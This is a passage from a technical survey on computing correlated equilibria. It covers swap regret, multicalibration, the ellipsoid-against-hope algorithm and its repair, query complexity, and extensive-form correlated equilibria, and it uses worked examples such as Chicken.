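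Reaching an average swap regret of ε thus takes about N log N/ε² rounds, compared with log N/ε² for external regret. With 100 actions and ε = 0.01, this is 4.6 million rounds instead of 46,000, ignoring constants. That is manageable for a payoff table but impractical for a player with 2⁵⁰ pure strategies, so in such games the learner has to work with a smaller Φ in the compact coordinates.

Gordon and colleagues also extend the construction to strategy sets that are polytopes, flat-faced shapes such as the cube. They cut the polytope into simplices and run one copy per corner. A deviation is then linear on each piece, and the learner finds a fixed point by checking the pieces one at a time. If all players use a randomised version that plays only corners, the history of play converges to a correlated equilibrium. But the number of corners replaces N, so players with many binary decisions gain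 nothing.

No algorithm can avoid the factor N, because Blum and Mansour proved a lower bound of order √(TN) on total swap regret. This left a gap of √(log N), which *A Tight Lower Bound and Efficient Reduction for Swap Regret* (Ito, 2020) closed with a finer analysis of the same environment. In every round, each action in one half of the set loses 0 or 1 on a coin toss, and each action in the other half loses exactly 1/2. Once the learner has played an action 8T/N times, that action is blocked, meaning that it loses 1 in every later round. The learner therefore has to spread its play over many actions, playing each for a batch of about T/N rounds. Over any such batch, the best coin-toss action beats the average by about √((T/N) log N), and a swap deviation can gain this amount in every batch. With N batches, the total is √(TN log N). Blum and Mansour had to allow for the possibility that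 the best actions were already blocked, and Ito showed that this happens too rarely to matter.

Ito's theorem holds for large N and for T between about N log N and N^1.5/log N. Its bound applies to regret measured on the actions the learner draws, whereas the definition above uses the probabilities xₜ. This difference matters because, when regret is measured on the probabilities and ε is fixed, the algorithm in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* needs a number of rounds that is only polylogarithmic in N, though it grows exponentially in 1/ε.

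Ito also found a version of the reduction that cuts the updating work by a factor of N. In each round it draws one of the N copies at random from the stationary distribution and updates only that copy. The method also works for learners who see only the payoff of the action they took, such as a commuter who learns the travel time only on the route taken. In that setting its total swap regret is of order N√T, compared with N√(NT log N) for Blum and Mansour's version.

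### When everyone runs the same algorithm

Against an arbitrary environment, no algorithm can guarantee average regret that shrinks faster than 1/√T. But when the other players are also learning and all adjust their strategies gradually, each player's payoff vector changes slowly from round to round and is easy to predict. Optimistic multiplicative weights uses this by counting the latest payoff vector twice, on the assumption that the next one will be similar.

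This works well for external regret, but for swap regret the stationary distribution can change abruptly even when the N copies change smoothly. *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning for Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player General-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2021) handles this with a classical formula that writes the stationary distribution as a sum over trees. With two actions, the weights of A and B are proportional to the probabilities of moving from B to A and from A to B, which are 0.3 and 0.1 in the example above. The paper proves that if all players use such dynamics, total swap regret grows like log⁴T, and the history of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria at a rate of log⁴T/T. The best earlier rate was T^(−3/4).

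*Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with O(log T) Swap Regret in Multiplayer Games* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2022) reduced the regret bound from log⁴T to log T and kept the √T guarantee against adversarial players. After a million rounds, ignoring factors other than those in T, log⁴T/T is 0.036, which is worse than the 0.001 of the ordinary 1/√T rate, while log T/T is 0.000014. Both results also depend on the numbers of players and actions, and the fast rate disappears if some players use a different algorithm.

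### Why fixed points are hard to avoid

Gordon and colleagues' reduction computes a fixed point in every round. Hazan and Kale showed that a better algorithm could not remove the need for fixed-point computation, by proving that for a finite set Φ of continuous functions, an efficient no-Φ-regret algorithm exists if and only if there is an FPTAS for the fixed points of the functions in Φ and their weighted averages.

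The reduction gives one half of this equivalence. For the other half, suppose that someone has a no-Φ-regret algorithm and wants a fixed point of some φ in Φ. They can run the algorithm and take the part of the environment themselves. When the algorithm plays xₜ, they return the payoff vector of length 1 that points from xₜ towards φ(xₜ),

vₜ = (φ(xₜ) − xₜ) / ‖φ(xₜ) − xₜ‖.

In that round, applying φ would have gained vₜ · (φ(xₜ) − xₜ) = ‖φ(xₜ) − xₜ‖, the distance between the two points. If this distance were above ε in every round, the average regret would also be above ε. But the algorithm guarantees that its average regret eventually falls below ε, after about 1/ε² rounds if it has the usual 1/√T rate. By then, it must have played at least one point within ε of its image under φ.

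Minimising regret against even a single deviation can be PPAD-hard. If the deviation is the continuous map from Nash's proof, a learner that efficiently kept its regret low would find approximate Nash equilibria. So a small Φ can still be hard to handle if it contains a complicated function. Linear deviations avoid this difficulty because a linear program can find their fixed points on a polytope.

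The theorem does not prove that Φ-equilibria are hard to compute, because its proof relies on an environment that reacts to the learner in the worst possible way, and the other players in a game need not do so. The theorem also assumes that the learner plays a single point xₜ in each round. If the learner may play a distribution over points, the same argument produces only an expected fixed point, which is a distribution under which φ(x) and x have the same mean. Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed how to find one without solving a PPAD-hard problem.

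### Forecasting instead of fixed points

In 1997, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a second way to reach correlated equilibrium. Each player forecasts what the others will do and plays a best response to the forecast. The forecasts have to be calibrated. For example, if a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which they forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain.

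In Chicken, for example, suppose Row forecasts in two-thirds of the rounds that Column will yield with probability 1/2, and in the rest that Column will certainly yield. Row's best response is to yield in the first group and dare in the second. If the forecasts are calibrated, Column yields in half of the first group and all of the second, so Row could not have gained by responding differently to either forecast. If Column forecasts in the same way, the three profiles without a crash each occur in a third of the rounds. This is the mediator's correlated equilibrium described at the beginning, with forecasts in place of recommendations.

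The same reasoning works in general. A swap deviation changes the learner's response to each forecast, but when the forecasts are calibrated, that response is already the best one on average. However, full calibration can take a very large number of rounds. The best possible average error for forecasts of d-dimensional vectors after T rounds shrinks like T^(−1/(d+2)), so with d = 10 an error of 0.1 takes about 10¹² rounds, ignoring constants. Minimising swap regret in a normal-form game takes far fewer, so full calibration must be a stronger condition than the equilibrium requires.

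Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, worked out how much of it a given Φ needs. They use multicalibration, which computer scientists introduced in 2018 as a definition of algorithmic fairness. In their version, the learner forecasts the payoff vector vₜ by drawing pₜ from a distribution of its choice. A test is a function h that assigns a vector to every forecast, and the forecasts pass if the average of h(pₜ) · (vₜ − pₜ) over all rounds is close to zero or below. Passing means that nobody can use h to predict the direction of the forecasting errors. The forecasts are multicalibrated for a set of tests if they pass all of them.

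Let σ(p) be the learner's best response to the forecast p, with some fixed rule for ties. Each deviation φ has a matching test, h(p) = φ(σ(p)) − σ(p). If the learner plays xₜ = σ(pₜ), its missed gain from φ in round t is

vₜ · (φ(xₜ) − xₜ) = h(pₜ) · (vₜ − pₜ) + h(pₜ) · pₜ.

The last term is the gain from φ if the forecast were exactly right, and it is never positive because xₜ is a best response to the forecast. The test bounds the average of the other term. The Φ-regret is therefore no larger than the multicalibration error, and the learner only has to pass the tests that come from Φ.

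To build the forecasts, Farina and Perdomo follow the pattern of Gordon and colleagues. In each round t, an ordinary regret minimiser proposes a test hₜ, and the learner picks a distribution over forecasts p for which the expected value of hₜ(p) · (v − p) is at most a tiny ε for every possible payoff vector v. They call the problem of finding this distribution an expected variational inequality. The proposed test therefore detects almost no error in any round. Since the minimiser has low regret, no other test in the set can do much better over time, so the forecasts pass all of them.

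In one dimension, a simple argument shows that such a distribution exists, even for a discontinuous test. Let payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If hₜ(0) ≤ 0, the forecast 0 works, because v − 0 is never negative. If hₜ(1) ≥ 0, the forecast 1 works, because v − 1 is never positive. Otherwise hₜ is positive at 0 and negative at 1, and repeatedly halving the interval finds either a point where hₜ is zero, which works, or two points very close together where hₜ has opposite signs. In the second case, the learner mixes the two points so that the average of hₜ is zero. The terms involving v then cancel, and the remaining error is at most proportional to the distance between the points, so each halving doubles the accuracy. In higher dimensions, there are also algorithms whose running time is polynomial in d and log(1/ε).

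This route avoids a practical obstacle in the earlier one, where the inner algorithm must propose functions that map X into itself, since otherwise there may be no fixed point. For many strategy sets, it is difficult to describe all such functions. The forecasting learner always plays a best response σ(p), which lies in X by definition, so the set of tests can be larger and simpler than Φ requires. For linear deviations φ(x) = Mx, the tests are (M − I)σ(p), where I is the identity matrix, and the learner can replace them with Aσ(p) for all matrices A up to a certain norm. Gradient descent handles that set easily. The same approach covers some infinite-dimensional classes of deviations for which Farina and Perdomo know of no earlier algorithm.

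This approach requires the learner to play a distribution over strategies, as expected fixed points also do. Each expected variational inequality takes only log(1/ε) time to solve, but the regret minimiser that uses these solutions still needs a number of rounds that grows polynomially in 1/ε. Anagnostides, Farina and Zhang (2026), in *Phi-Regret and Multicalibration*, note that nobody knows whether forecasting can also give fast offline algorithms, which would let a single computer with access to the whole game compute an equilibrium to many digits of accuracy.

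## Exact correlated equilibria in polynomial time

The learning algorithms of the previous section can approach an equilibrium but cannot compute one to high precision. Linear programming can find an exact correlated equilibrium when the whole game is given explicitly. In *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games*, Farina and Pipis (2024) point out that "exact" only makes sense when payoffs are rational. For other games, the corresponding standard is to compute an ε-approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in log(1/ε).

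### The linear program

In a game with n players and m actions each, the unknowns are the probabilities of the mⁿ action profiles, which must be nonnegative and add up to 1. There is also one incentive constraint, an inequality, for every player and every ordered pair of different actions, for a total of n · m(m − 1).

Chicken has four incentive constraints and four unknowns, the probabilities YY, YD, DY and DD, where YD is the probability that Row yields and Column dares. Row obeys the advice to yield if 6 · YY + 2 · YD ≥ 7 · YY, which simplifies to 2 · YD ≥ YY. Row obeys the advice to dare if DY ≥ 2 · DD. Column's two constraints are 2 · DY ≥ YY and YD ≥ 2 · DD.

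The program can also maximise an objective, such as the drivers' combined payoff. The solution is then YY = 1/2 and YD = DY = 1/4, which gives each driver 5.25, compared with 5 in the earlier example. As *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains, an algorithm can optimise any linear function over the correlated or coarse correlated equilibria in time polynomial in the number of profiles.

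The number of profiles is the difficulty:

| Game | Payoffs to list | Unknowns | Incentive constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 players, 10 actions | 200 | 100 | 180 |
| 20 players, 2 actions | 21 million | 1 million | 40 |
| 100 players, 2 actions | 1.3 × 10³² | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 200 |

The program counts as efficient when the input is a payoff table, because the table has n · mⁿ entries, more than the program has unknowns. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden call such problems easy "for the wrong reason" in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* (2008). Nobody could write down the payoffs in the third row, so any game with 100 players that people want to analyse must have a shorter description.

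### Games with short descriptions

Graphical games and polymatrix games are two such families. A polymatrix game with 100 players and two actions each takes 39,600 numbers to describe, four payoffs for each of the 9,900 ordered pairs of players. In a congestion game, an action is a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the delay on each resource depends only on how many players use it.

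Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's algorithm needs a game's description to have two properties. The first, polynomial type, means that the number of players and the number of actions of each player are at most polynomial in the length of the description. The second, the polynomial expectation property, means that an algorithm can compute any player's expected payoff in polynomial time when all players randomise independently with given probabilities.

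The second property is not automatic, because independent play can give positive probability to all mⁿ profiles. In a graphical game, going through the action combinations of a player's neighbours is enough. In a polymatrix game, a player's expected payoff is the sum of their expected payoffs in the two-player games.

Congestion games take slightly more work. Suppose three other drivers use a bridge with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. Adding them one at a time gives the distribution of the number of other cars:

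| Drivers counted | 0 cars | 1 car | 2 cars | 3 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | | |
| First two | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | |
| All three | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

If crossing takes 10 minutes with up to one other car, 20 minutes with two and 60 minutes with three, the expected crossing time is 15.5 minutes. With 99 other drivers, the last row would have 100 entries, while there would be 2⁹⁹ combinations of drivers.

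Small changes to a game can destroy the property. If a player's payoff is the largest of the payoffs in the two-player games instead of their sum, we can no longer find the expected payoff by adding the expected payoffs from each game. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden left this case open. They also left open games in which a Boolean circuit computes the payoffs, where finding the expected payoff is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

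### The ellipsoid method against hope

For compact games, the linear program has a polynomial number of constraints but exponentially many unknowns. Every linear program has a dual, in which unknowns and constraints change places. Here the dual has one unknown for each incentive constraint, a weight yᵢ(a, b) ≥ 0 that one can read as player i's tendency to switch from a to b. It has one inequality for each profile z:

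Σᵢ Σ_b yᵢ(zᵢ, b) · [uᵢ(b, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(z)] ≥ 1.

The left side, which we call the weighted gain, is the total gain from switching at z, summed over all players with the weights y. The dual constraints require the weighted gain to be at least 1 in every profile.

If the game has a correlated equilibrium, no such weights exist, because no switch from a to b has a positive expected gain in equilibrium. The average weighted gain therefore cannot be positive, but the dual requires it to be at least 1. Conversely, by linear programming duality, if no such weights exist, the game has a correlated equilibrium.

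Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler used duality in 1989 to prove that every game has a correlated equilibrium without relying on Nash's theorem. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden rewrote the argument for this linear program. Given any weights y, treat player i's weights as the transition rates of a Markov chain on player i's actions, and let qᵢ be a stationary distribution of that chain. For each action, the probability flowing out then equals the probability flowing in:

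qᵢ(a) · Σ_b yᵢ(a, b) = Σ_b qᵢ(b) · yᵢ(b, a).

Suppose the players randomise independently with these distributions. The weighted gain from player i switching from a to b counts the expected payoff of b positively and that of a negatively. Inflow and outflow balance at every action, so these terms cancel and the expected weighted gain is zero. The weighted gain therefore cannot be at least 1 in every profile, so y does not solve the dual.

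In Chicken, suppose all four weights are 1. Each driver's stationary distribution then puts probability 1/2 on each action. The weighted gain is 2 when both yield, because each would gain 1 by daring. It is −3 when exactly one driver dares and 4 when both do. Its average is (2 − 3 − 3 + 4)/4 = 0.

This turns an existence proof into a computational tool. The ellipsoid method tests whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution. It starts with a ball large enough to contain a solution if there is one, and checks the centre. If the centre violates an inequality, the method discards the part of the ball on the wrong side and encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. It repeats this with each new centre until it finds a solution or the ellipsoid is too small to contain the solution set. The method needs only a subroutine that produces one violated inequality, called a cut, for each centre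 that is not a solution, so it can run without the full list of inequalities.

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden run this method on the dual even though they know it has no solution, and they call this "ellipsoid against hope". The algorithm uses the Markov chains to find the cuts. For each centre y, it computes the product distribution of the qᵢ and averages the dual's inequalities with those probabilities. Any solution would satisfy the averaged inequality, but y violates it because the left side is 0 instead of at least 1. In the Chicken example, the cut requires the two drivers' total weight on switching from dare to yield to exceed their total weight on switching from yield to dare by at least 4.

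After polynomially many steps, the method stops without a solution, and the equilibrium is built from its list of cuts. Anagnostides, Farina and Zhang (2026), in *Ellipsoid Against Hope*, describe this last step as a small zero-sum game in which one side picks weights y and the other picks a cut. For every y, some cut on the list rules it out. By the minimax theorem, a single mixture of the cuts therefore rules out every y. The corresponding mixture of product distributions leaves no player with a profitable switch, so it is a correlated equilibrium.

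The algorithm finds the mixture by solving a linear program with one unknown per cut. Each coefficient is a probability times the difference between two expected payoffs under independent play, and the algorithm uses the polynomial expectation property to compute these payoffs. The output is a mixture of polynomially many product distributions, from which a mediator can easily sample.

Blum and Mansour's learner also plays the stationary distribution of a Markov chain, but its transition probabilities come from regret minimisers. This algorithm takes them from the centres of shrinking ellipsoids, and the number of steps grows only with log(1/ε). However, it requires central control, so players could not follow it in a repeated game against arbitrary opponents.

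### A precision error and its repair

The 2008 analysis contained an error. The ellipsoid method showed only that the dual had no solution inside the starting ball, but Papadimitriou and Roughgarden inferred that the cuts by themselves had no solution anywhere.

Chicken shows what can go wrong. Suppose the weights are the same for both drivers at every step, so that every cut comes from a distribution in which both yield with the same probability q. Give each driver weight θ on switching from yield to dare and 2θ on the reverse. The cut for q then works out as

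2θ(3q − 2)² ≥ 1.

The cut for q = 1/2 holds when θ is at least 2, and the cut for q = 0.67 holds when θ is at least 5,000. For every q except 2/3, the cut holds once θ is large enough, so any finite list of such cuts has a solution, possibly far outside the starting ball. A finite list therefore gives an equilibrium only if it includes the cut for q = 2/3, the probability of yielding in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

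In Chicken the algorithm might reach 2/3 exactly. *Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm* (Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, 2010) gives a game in which it cannot reach an exact equilibrium. Three players each choose 0 or 1, and all receive the same payoff, which is the number of players who chose 1, or 0 if all three did. From a symmetric start, the algorithm only produces distributions in which the three players randomise identically. The only correlated equilibrium that is a mixture of such distributions has each player choose 0 with probability 1 − 1/√3, about 0.423. This number is irrational, so an algorithm that calculates with fractions never reaches it. Yet the game has a simple equilibrium, in which two players choose 1, the third chooses 0 and each gets 2.

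Starting with a bigger ball does not obviously help. The algorithm rounds each probability to a multiple of 1/K to keep the numbers short. A product of n such probabilities has denominator Kⁿ, so writing the cuts with integer coefficients multiplies those coefficients by up to Kⁿ. Larger coefficients require a larger ball, which requires finer rounding and therefore a larger K. Stein and colleagues showed that, with the usual bounds, no choice of ball and rounding satisfies both requirements.

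They still repaired the algorithm for approximate equilibria by capping every weight at 1/ε, which fixes the size of the ball in advance. The cuts may still have solutions beyond the cap, but the resulting error in the equilibrium is at most ε. In the Chicken example, when each driver independently yields with probability 0.67, neither can gain more than 0.0067 by deviating. The repaired algorithm runs in time polynomial in log(1/ε).

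Stein and colleagues withdrew their paper eleven days after posting it, without giving a reason. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden nevertheless acknowledged the flaw in an addendum, and anyone can check the three-player counterexample by hand.

Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2010), in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, restored the exact result by making each cut from a single dual inequality that the centre y violates, rather than from an average of the inequalities. Such an inequality must exist, because if the average weighted gain is zero, the gain is zero or less in some profile. Searching all mⁿ profiles would take too long, so the algorithm finds a suitable one by fixing the players' actions one at a time.

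In Chicken with all weights equal to 1, the search starts with each player choosing by a fair coin toss, which gives an expected weighted gain of 0. The expectation becomes (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5 if Row yields and +0.5 if Row dares, so the algorithm fixes "yield" for Row. The weighted gain is then 2 if Column yields and −3 if Column dares, so the algorithm fixes "dare" for Column. At each step, the current expectation is an average over the next player's actions, so some action always keeps it at zero or below. The search takes at most n · m evaluations of the weighted gain under independent play.

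The new cut requires −2 times Row's weight on switching to dare, minus Column's weight on switching to yield, to be at least 1. No nonnegative weights satisfy this, so one cut is enough, and the equilibrium is the profile in which Row yields and Column dares.

Each cut is now one of the dual's own inequalities, so its coefficients are no larger than before, and a ball that is large enough for the dual is also large enough for the list of cuts. This removes the feedback between rounding and ball size. A smaller remaining problem is that the ellipsoid method cannot distinguish a system with no solutions from one whose solution set has no volume. Jiang and Leyton-Brown solve this by tightening the inequalities slightly. If the tightened system had a solution, every point near it would solve the original system, whose solution set would then have volume.

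The output is also simpler. It is a list of at most 1 + n · m(m − 1) profiles with rational probabilities, one profile for each constraint that can matter. For 100 players with two actions each, that is at most 201 of about 10³⁰ profiles. Researchers already knew that such short lists exist in every game, but they had no efficient way to find one. A later version of the paper (2013) applies the same repair to a procedure by Hart and Yishay Mansour, in which players who each know only their own payoffs reach an equilibrium by exchanging a polynomial number of bits.

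The algorithm is mainly a theoretical result. Jiang and Leyton-Brown bound the number of ellipsoid steps by a multiple of N⁶ log u, where N is nm² and u is the largest payoff. For 100 players with two actions each, N⁶ is about 4 × 10¹⁵. Jiang and Leyton-Brown say the bound can be improved. The first open problem on Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's list is to find faster algorithms that avoid the ellipsoid method.

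### How many payoffs an algorithm must look up

The polynomial expectation property does more work than it may seem to. Suppose instead that an algorithm knows nothing about the structure of the game and can only look up the payoffs at one pure profile at a time. Hart and Nisan (2013), in *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria*, determined how many lookups, or queries, it then needs when each of the n players has two actions:

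| | Randomised algorithm | Deterministic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Approximate equilibrium** | about n log n | exponential in n |
| **Exact equilibrium** | exponential in n | exponential in n |

The top left entry comes from regret minimisation with ε fixed. In each round, the players draw actions at random, and each player looks up the payoffs of all their own actions against the others' draws. With n players, m actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected number of queries is at most 32nm · ln(2nm)/ε². For 100 players, two actions each and ε = 0.1, this bound is under four million, while the game has about 10³⁰ profiles.

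Babichenko and Barman (2013), in *Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibrium*, had shown that deterministic algorithms need exponentially many queries to compute an exact correlated equilibrium. This left open whether randomness or approximation alone would make polynomially many queries enough. Hart and Nisan proved that both are necessary.

For deterministic algorithms, their lower bound holds even for ε = 1/2 and payoffs of 0 or 1. The action profiles are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and each edge changes one player's action. That player gets 0 at one end of the edge and 1 at the other, and an arrow points to the end with payoff 1. In a 1/2-approximate equilibrium, a player who always does the opposite of the advice gains at most 1/2. Summing this bound over the players shows that some recommended corner has at least n/4 incoming arrows.

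An adversary who chooses the payoffs as the algorithm asks for them can prevent it from finding such a corner. Whenever the algorithm queries a corner, the adversary makes all the undecided edges there point outwards. The corner can then have n/4 incoming arrows only if the algorithm has already queried that many of its neighbours. An algorithm that makes at most 2^(n/8 − 1) queries can't exploit this, because small sets of corners contain few edges. One can therefore reorder its queries, at most doubling their number, so that it queries each corner before it has queried n/4 of that corner's neighbours. The bound is only about 3,000 queries for 100 players, but it exceeds 10¹⁴ for 400 players.

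For exact equilibria, Hart and Nisan construct a game in which an algorithm must find the end of a path on the cube. The path first visits every corner and then takes n · 2^(n/3) random steps. The payoffs make each step along it slightly more profitable than the last, so the players' gains from switching add up to more than zero at every corner except the final one. An exact equilibrium must give positive probability to a corner where this sum is zero or negative, so it must include the end of the path. Because the position of a random walk on the cube soon depends little on where it started, the algorithm can find the end only by following the path or guessing.

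This second bound requires payoffs with about n binary digits, and Hart and Nisan do not know whether it holds for payoffs of 0 and 1. The complexity it bounds also includes the length of the output list. Running a learning algorithm at high precision and rounding the result doesn't avoid the bound, because the required precision would be exponential.

Jiang and Leyton-Brown's algorithm is both deterministic and exact, but it does not contradict these theorems because it uses expected payoffs. Computing one player's expected payoff when everyone randomises uniformly can take mⁿ lookups of pure profiles, whereas a compact game's description allows it to be computed efficiently. No algorithm can match the result without efficient access to expected payoffs.

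Nash equilibria are harder to find than correlated equilibria in this model too. *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games* (2014) recounts Babichenko's proof that even randomised algorithms need exponentially many queries to find an approximate Nash equilibrium. For games with a concise description, a polynomial number of queries is enough, so the difficulty lies in the computation after the queries.

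### Why the number of actions must be polynomial

The dual has one weight for each player and each ordered pair of that player's actions, about nm² in all. That is 9,000 weights for 100 players with ten actions each, but about 2¹⁰⁰ for a single player with fifty binary decisions, where m is 2⁵⁰. The ellipsoid method can handle exponentially many inequalities but not exponentially many unknowns, because it computes the centre of each ellipsoid, which has one coordinate per unknown. Each player's Markov chain also has m states, so its stationary distribution is a list of m probabilities.

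The polynomial-type requirement excludes such games, including most game trees. For these games, the original linear program has exponentially many unknowns and constraints, and Papadimitriou and Roughgarden knew of no standard technique for solving such programs. Their open problems include the question "Is there an approach to finding correlated equilibria in games of exponential type". Their examples are extensive-form games, congestion games whose actions are all the paths through a network, and games defined by circuits. In 2026, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues resolved several of these problems, mostly by proving hardness.

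The size of the dual depends on the number of coefficients needed to describe a deviation, which can be far smaller than the number of strategies. If Φ contains only the linear maps, the player with fifty binary decisions needs 2,550 coefficients instead of 2¹⁰⁰ weights. The ellipsoid method can handle a dual of that size if an algorithm can check whether given coefficients describe a valid deviation and can find a substitute for the stationary distribution. For linear deviations, the substitute is an ordinary fixed point. For some nonlinear deviations, it is an expected fixed point, which a second ellipsoid method computes within each step of the first.

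## Restricted deviations in sequential games

Requiring every player to have few actions rules out most games played on trees, where players move in turn and gain information as they play. One remedy is to use the order of play to limit what a deviating player can know and do.

### Trees, information sets and plans

An extensive-form game is played on a tree, from the root to a leaf that determines every player's payoff. At each node before the leaf, either a player chooses a branch or chance does, with known probabilities, as in a card shuffle. Nodes that a player can't tell apart, because of hidden cards or moves, form an information set, and the player must choose the same way at all of them. In a game with perfect recall, players never forget what they knew or did, so a player's own earlier moves are the same at every node in one of their information sets.

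A pure strategy, here called a plan, specifies one action at every information set. Suppose each of two players privately receives one of 50 cards and then picks one of two actions. The game tree has 50 · 50 · 4 = 10,000 leaves, but each player has 2⁵⁰ plans.

Perfect recall allows a much shorter description. *Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2021) uses a small tree as an example. Player 1 first chooses action 1 or 2 at information set A. After action 1, Player 2's move leads to B, where Player 1 chooses 3 or 4, or to C, where Player 1 chooses 5 or 6. After action 2, Player 1 chooses 7 or 8 at D without seeing Player 2's move. Sixteen plans cover all four information sets, but only six differ in practice, because a player who chooses 1 never reaches D and a player who chooses 2 never reaches B or C.

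The sequence form gives each action x(a) the probability that Player 1 chooses it and all their own earlier actions on the way to it. Here is one mixed strategy in both notations:

| Action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability once there | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Sequence form x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |

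A vector of nonnegative numbers is a valid strategy exactly when

x(1) + x(2) = 1, x(3) + x(4) = x(1), x(5) + x(6) = x(1), x(7) + x(8) = x(2).

These constraints are linear, so the strategies form a polytope whose corners are the six plans. The probability of reaching a leaf is one entry of x times factors that Player 1 doesn't control, so Player 1's payoff is linear in x. It would not be linear in the numbers in the first row of the table, because we would have to multiply several of them to get that probability. In the card game, describing a strategy this way takes 100 numbers instead of 2⁵⁰.

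### When the advice arrives

A correlated equilibrium of a sequential game is a correlated equilibrium of the equivalent normal-form game, in which each action is a plan for the whole game. The mediator must therefore give each player a full plan before play begins, including moves for situations that may never come up. A player can then use the advice for one situation to decide what to do in another.

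Von Stengel and Forges (2008), in *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium*, show how much this matters with a signalling game. Chance makes a student good or bad with probability 1/2 each, and only the student finds out which. The student applies for a research job by sending a professor one of two free signals, X or Y, and the professor accepts or refuses. The student's payoff comes first:

| | Professor accepts | Professor refuses |
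|---|---|---|
| **Good student** | 4, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **Bad student** | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |

Suppose the mediator hands out complete plans. The student's plan contains a signal for each type, so a bad student can look up the good student's signal and send that. In equilibrium, the professor must therefore accept bad students with a probability b at least as high as the probability g for good ones. The professor's expected payoff is 6 + 2g − 3b, which is at most 6 − g because b ≥ g. Refusing everyone gives 6, so g = 0 and therefore b = 0, which means that no student gets the job in any correlated equilibrium.

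Now suppose the mediator waits until the student knows their type and recommends a signal for that type only. The mediator secretly tosses a coin to choose X or Y as the password and advises the professor to accept the student only if they send it. A good student is told the password, and a bad student is told a signal chosen by a second, independent coin toss. A bad student has a 1/2 chance of being accepted whichever signal they send, so they can't gain by disobeying. When the advice is to accept, the student is good with probability 2/3, so the professor expects 6⅔ from accepting and 6 from refusing. When the advice is to refuse, the student is certainly bad. The expected payoffs are 3.5 for the student and 6.5 for the professor, which are both higher than in any correlated equilibrium.

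This second arrangement is von Stengel and Forges's extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE). The mediator draws complete plans but reveals each recommended move only when the player reaches the information set where it applies. A player who disobeys gets no further advice. *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm, 2019) added a coarse version (EFCCE), in which players at each information set must decide whether to obey before they see the move. In this setting, the coarse correlated equilibrium from earlier sections is called the normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium (NFCCE).

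| Concept | When a player decides whether to obey | Advice after disobeying |
|---|---|---|
| **CE** | before play, having seen the whole plan | the player already has all of it |
| **EFCE** | at each information set, having seen the move for it | none |
| **EFCCE** | at each information set, before seeing the move | none |
| **NFCCE** | before play, having seen nothing | none |

The less players know when they decide, the fewer deviations they have, and the sets of equilibria grow accordingly:

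CE ⊆ LCE ⊆ EFCE ⊆ EFCCE ⊆ NFCCE.

The signalling game shows that several of these differ. When the bad student deviates by sending the good student's signal, this copies some entries of x to others, so the deviation is linear. The argument against hiring therefore applies to every LCE as well, and the password arrangement is an EFCE but not an LCE.

Now suppose a bad student receives the password only one time in six. A student who must commit before learning their type expects 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 from obeying and the same from any fixed pair of signals. The professor expects 7.5 from obeying and at most 6 from any fixed policy, so this is an NFCCE. It is not an EFCCE, because a student who has just learned that they are bad expects 1 from obeying and 3 from choosing their own signal.

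EFCE and EFCCE coincide in this game because each player moves only once and has two options. They differ in the earlier three-action game that separated CE from CCE. A simultaneous-move game written as a tree has one information set per player, so its EFCEs are its correlated equilibria and its EFCCEs are its coarse correlated equilibria. Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm found that EFCE, EFCCE and NFCCE also allow three different sets of expected payoffs in a less artificial game, in which a smuggler bargains with a sheriff.

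### Trigger deviations

The EFCE is the Φ-equilibrium for trigger deviations. A trigger deviation consists of a trigger action a at an information set j and a continuation strategy y for j and everything after it. The player follows the mediator's recommendations until the mediator recommends a at j, then ignores the mediator and plays y from there on. In an EFCCE, the player switches to y on reaching j, whatever the recommendation there.

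In the sequence form, a trigger deviation turns x into a new strategy x′. It first sets the entries for a and all actions after a to 0, then adds x(a) · y(s) to the entry of every action s at j or later. For example, applying the trigger "1 at A" with the continuation "play 2, then 7" to the strategy in the table above moves the probability of 0.5 on action 1 to actions 2 and 7. This gives x′(2) = 1 and x′(7) = x′(8) = 0.5, and the other entries are 0. Every entry of x′ is linear in x, which is why every LCE is an EFCE.

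A player can have exponentially many trigger deviations, since y can be any plan for the rest of the tree. The best continuation for a given trigger is still easy to find by working backwards from the leaves and choosing the best action at each information set. This method does not work for the exponentially many complete swap deviations, because a swap can make the move at one information set depend on the advice for all the others.

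The ellipsoid method against hope exploits this structure, because its dual needs only one weight for each pair of a trigger and an action that could follow it, or 200 weights per player in the card game. Any such set of weights amounts to a weighted average of trigger deviations, and a fixed point of that average replaces the stationary distribution. The algorithm computes expected payoffs by adding up the contributions of the leaves.

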